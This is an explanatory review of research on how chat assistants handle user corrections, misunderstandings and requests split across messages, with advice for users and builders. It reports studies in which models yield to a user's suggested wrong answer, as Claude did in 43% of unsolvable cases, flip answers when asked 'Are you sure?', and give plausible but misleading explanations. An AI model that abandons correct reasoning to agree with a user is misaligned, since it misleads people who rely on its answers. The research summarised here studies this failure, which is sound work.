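In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested repair by giving five models 2,511 solvable maths problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones. In one unsolvable problem, Faye arranges her crayons and pencils in 16 rows with −6 crayons in each. A person would probably ask whether the minus sign was a mistake. Claude multiplied the numbers and answered −96.

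After each answer, the researchers challenged the model in three separate versions of the conversation, using a different question in each. They asked "Are you sure?", whether the model was sure that its particular answer was correct, or "Shouldn't it be 36?" They always suggested 36 because it was a plausible size but never the right answer. The ranges in the table cover the three challenges.

| Model | Solvable problems answered correctly | Unsolvable problems recognised | Correct answers kept when challenged (solvable) | Wrong answers corrected when challenged (unsolvable) |
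|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98.0–98.3% | 13–46% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70b | 95% | 18% | 56.6–69.1% | 45–52% |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.3 | 85% | 40% | 63.1–92.2% | about 20–30% |

No model reliably started a repair itself. All five gave a number for more than half of the unsolvable problems, though the instruction to put the final answer in a box may have encouraged this. The share of these answers that also mentioned something wrong with the problem ranged from 42% for Phi-4 to 70% for Claude, according to a simple classifier that was right only about three-quarters of the time.

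When challenged, GPT-4o and Phi-4 mostly kept their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek's model changed its answers much more often. This lowered its accuracy on the solvable problems, where it had usually been right, and raised it on the unsolvable ones, from 18% to 54%. (An appendix gives its accuracy on solvable problems after the challenges as 37%, but the figures in the table imply at least 54%.) Mistral's behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. It kept 92% of its correct answers when the challenge repeated the answer, but only about 63% after either of the other two wordings.

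Claude held firm on solvable problems, but when the researchers suggested 36 as the answer to unsolvable ones, it gave that answer to 1,127 of 2,600 (43%). It did so roughly 200 times as often as after challenges that didn't mention 36. GPT-4o was the only model that did not tend to adopt the suggestion. Perhaps Claude could check a suggested answer against its own working when a problem had a solution, but had nothing reliable to check it against otherwise.

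All of these models have successors, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The test also differs from most corrections of intent, because none of the challenges supplied the right answer or explained what the user had meant. A model should resist a user who is wrong about arithmetic, but it should accept the correction when Ana says she meant the 13th, because she knows which Friday she had in mind. If developers simply train a model to yield less, it may get better at resisting mistaken users but worse at accepting corrections like Ana's.

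### Whether correction requires understanding

Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, argue that a chatbot can help correct a misunderstanding without understanding what went wrong. They start from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view that people can communicate without sharing the same thoughts, since each listener makes their own sense of what they hear. On this view, a chatbot only has to produce replies that the user finds informative and appropriate. When a reply goes wrong, the user works out the problem and corrects it, and the chatbot bases its next reply on the words of the correction.

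They tried this with GPT-3.5, telling it, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." The chatbot took the violin to be the thing that broke. They then went back and tried different follow-up messages:

- When they mentioned pieces of glass without correcting anything, the chatbot switched to a broken bottle and didn't acknowledge the change.
- When they wrote that they had meant the bottle, not the violin, it apologised and retold the accident correctly.
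- When they wrote that "the other thing broke" and left glass everywhere, it apologised and said that a bottle seemed to have been dropped. In the original message, the violin was dropped.

Pütz and Esposito conclude that the chatbot was "accidentally correct" because the correction happened to contain the right details, and that it hadn't reinterpreted the first message. This is a reasonable reading of the last reply, but one example from an old model can't establish it for chatbots in general. A distracted person might make the same slip. Models can also depend on wording to different degrees, and if one handled every wording correctly, there would be no evidence for this part of the argument.

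Someone building an assistant might argue that reliable correction is enough, whatever happens inside the model. Conversation analysts judge people similarly, taking the absence of repair as a sign of understanding. Pütz and Esposito concede that the violin errors do little practical harm, because the user can keep correcting the chatbot until satisfied.

Stevens, Korus-Du and Boden take a more positive view of that effort in *The Art of Repair in Human-Agent Conversations*, an analysis of 21 real chats from different kinds of work. Users corrected facts, adjusted the style, hinted that something was wrong and reframed the task. Some repairs went in small steps, while others established shared ground or checked a result. Stevens and colleagues argue that people and chatbots establish what counts as correct as they go, so repair is more than a response to a failing system. This is close to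 Suchman's view of intent, and it fits a user who is still deciding what tone an essay should have. It fits the Acer user less well, since a link either works or doesn't. The study covers only 21 chats, so it can describe the kinds of repair but not how often they succeed.

Relying on correction also assumes that the user can recognise a right answer. Pütz and Esposito asked GPT-3.5 whether 9791 is a prime number. It said no, because 97 × 101 = 9797, which is a different number. Asked "Are you sure?", it apologised and said that 9791 was prime, which is true. Asked again, it apologised and returned to its first answer. A user who didn't already know the answer couldn't have told which reply was right. Ana, however, knows which Friday she meant, so she can judge the booking as soon as she sees the date. Reliable correction may well be enough for intent if the user can see the result, but it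 is a poor way to establish facts.

More recent evidence suggests that models can have trouble recognising repair. In *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation*, Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find other-initiated repair in recorded conversations between people. The models' labels agreed only weakly with those of human annotators, especially on when a listener was signalling trouble. The models relied more on characteristic words than on the surrounding conversation, and gave plausible but misleading explanations for their choices.

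The conversations were in French and Dutch, and the French set is small, with 47 requests for repair in seven hours of video calls, compared with 378 in eight hours of the Dutch face-to-face task (*Do Visual Features Improve Other-Initiated Repair Detection?*, 2026). Some of the difficulty probably comes from working with words alone. *Mm, Wat?* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of Dutch dialogue, found that adding prosody significantly improved automatic detection of these requests. Labelling someone else's conversation is also a different task from responding to "No, I meant the 13th", which contains most of the clues a model needs.

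### When the user's answer doesn't help

A clarifying question can make later correction unnecessary only if the assistant uses the answer. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) tested this with questions about companies' financial tables. In one conversation, a user asks for the percentage change in net sales "in that period", and the assistant asks which product category. The user replies "Frozen Kefir". To reach the right answer, 12.76%, the assistant has to combine that reply with the user's question and the years 2018 and 2019 from an earlier turn.

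Su and Healey trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on such conversations. Before training, the models almost never asked about ambiguous questions. Afterwards they asked about 68% and 71% of them, but the final answers remained poor:

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers when the model rightly asked a question | 28% | 18% |
| Correct final answers when the model rightly answered a clear question directly | 38% | 36% |

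Su and Healey conclude that the main problem is interpreting the user's reply. Their results only partly support this. The models also got most of the clear questions wrong, so they were weak at this kind of work in general. And if a model asked about the wrong thing, the simulated user replied only "irrelevant", which left the model without the missing detail. The low scores therefore reflect both bad questions and failures to use the answers to good ones. To separate the two, researchers could give the model the right question and the user's answer, then test only the final step. Builders should score the finished result as well as the decision to ask.

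### When a request arrives in pieces

Users often add details after the assistant has started answering, and handling these takes much the same skill as handling a correction. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting complete requests into parts. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. Given all this at once, a model can work out that he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long until Jay is ready, then reveals at most one further detail per message. A model that answers "three hours" before the user mentions the melting has to abandon that answer.

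Fifteen models averaged about 90% on complete requests and 65% on requests split across several messages. The six kinds of task included code, database queries and summaries. The models had an advantage on the split requests because they could try again after each message and the researchers counted their best attempt. Performance fell even in conversations with only two turns.

The researchers ran each conversation ten times to separate a loss of ability from a loss of consistency. They defined aptitude as the 90th-percentile score for a request, and unreliability as

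U = 90th-percentile score − 10th-percentile score

Aptitude fell by 15%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still do the task on a good run, but did much worse on a bad one. Laban and colleagues attribute this to overly long replies, premature final answers, wrong assumptions about missing details, and too much reliance on earlier attempts.

Newer models do better, but the problem remains. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, a retest by Laban's team found that the average relative loss had fallen from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues ran a similar test with five models. On a 100-point scale, splitting the request lowered scores by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek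 V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. These losses aren't directly comparable with Laban's because Li, Li and colleagues scored only the last answer.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies were hurting its performance. They replaced each reply with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write the final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks where the model had to issue commands to other software, and fell by 13 on code. On tasks with a simple right or wrong result, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, because repeating the same edit didn't always give the same result. Still, deleting every earlier reply may remove useful work along with wrong guesses.

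Training can remove much of the loss. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first taught small open models to hold back or ask while details were missing. They then trained each model to answer a request split across messages as it would have answered the complete one. On maths problems, the models reached 92% to 100% of their original performance on complete requests. This suggests that the models already had the ability and mostly needed to stop committing to answers too early. However, the test conversations always ended with every detail supplied, and real users don't say which message is their last.

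Another approach is to rewrite the conversation as one explicit instruction before the assistant answers. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to a gap between what users express and what models take them to mean. In its experiments, a second model did the rewriting, and this significantly reduced the loss.

### Signs of a failed correction, and remedies

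An apology is no evidence that a correction has worked. These signs are more useful:

- The assistant says it has "updated" the booking but doesn't give the new date and time. Ana should ask for the current details in full.
- The new result is suspiciously close to the old one, as when 6 pm becomes 6:45. The assistant has probably kept the reason for its mistake, so she should explain why the time was wrong.
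- A detail she has already corrected comes back. When she fixes the date, the booking returns to six o'clock.
- The answer changes every time she questions it. Asking again won't settle the matter, and she needs another source.

The first remedy is for the person to name the wrong detail, give the right one and explain why, as in "Friday the 13th, not the 6th, because that's when my mother can babysit". The violin example suggests that this is safer than "no, the other one".

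If that fails, Ana can restate the whole revised request: "Dinner for two at the Italian place, Friday 13 March, 8:30 pm. Ignore my daughter's bedtime." The assistant then doesn't have to assemble the current details from several messages.

After repeated failures, she should start a new chat with that complete request. Laban's team recommends asking the model to summarise everything the user has asked for and starting again from the summary. She should read it first, because it may repeat the model's misunderstanding. She should also carry over anything worth keeping, such as a working draft. A new chat won't remove a misleading note from the assistant's memory or cancel the table booked for the 6th, so she has to do those separately.

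A builder can make corrections easier by showing the current request as a short list that users can edit, and by giving the model that list with each new message. To test correction, the builder can start from conversations that contain a known wrong assumption and correct it in different ways, from "no, the 13th" to "that's too early". The assistant passes if it changes the wrong detail and everything that depended on it, and leaves the rest unchanged. The test should also include false factual claims from the user, so that an assistant can't pass by agreeing with everything.
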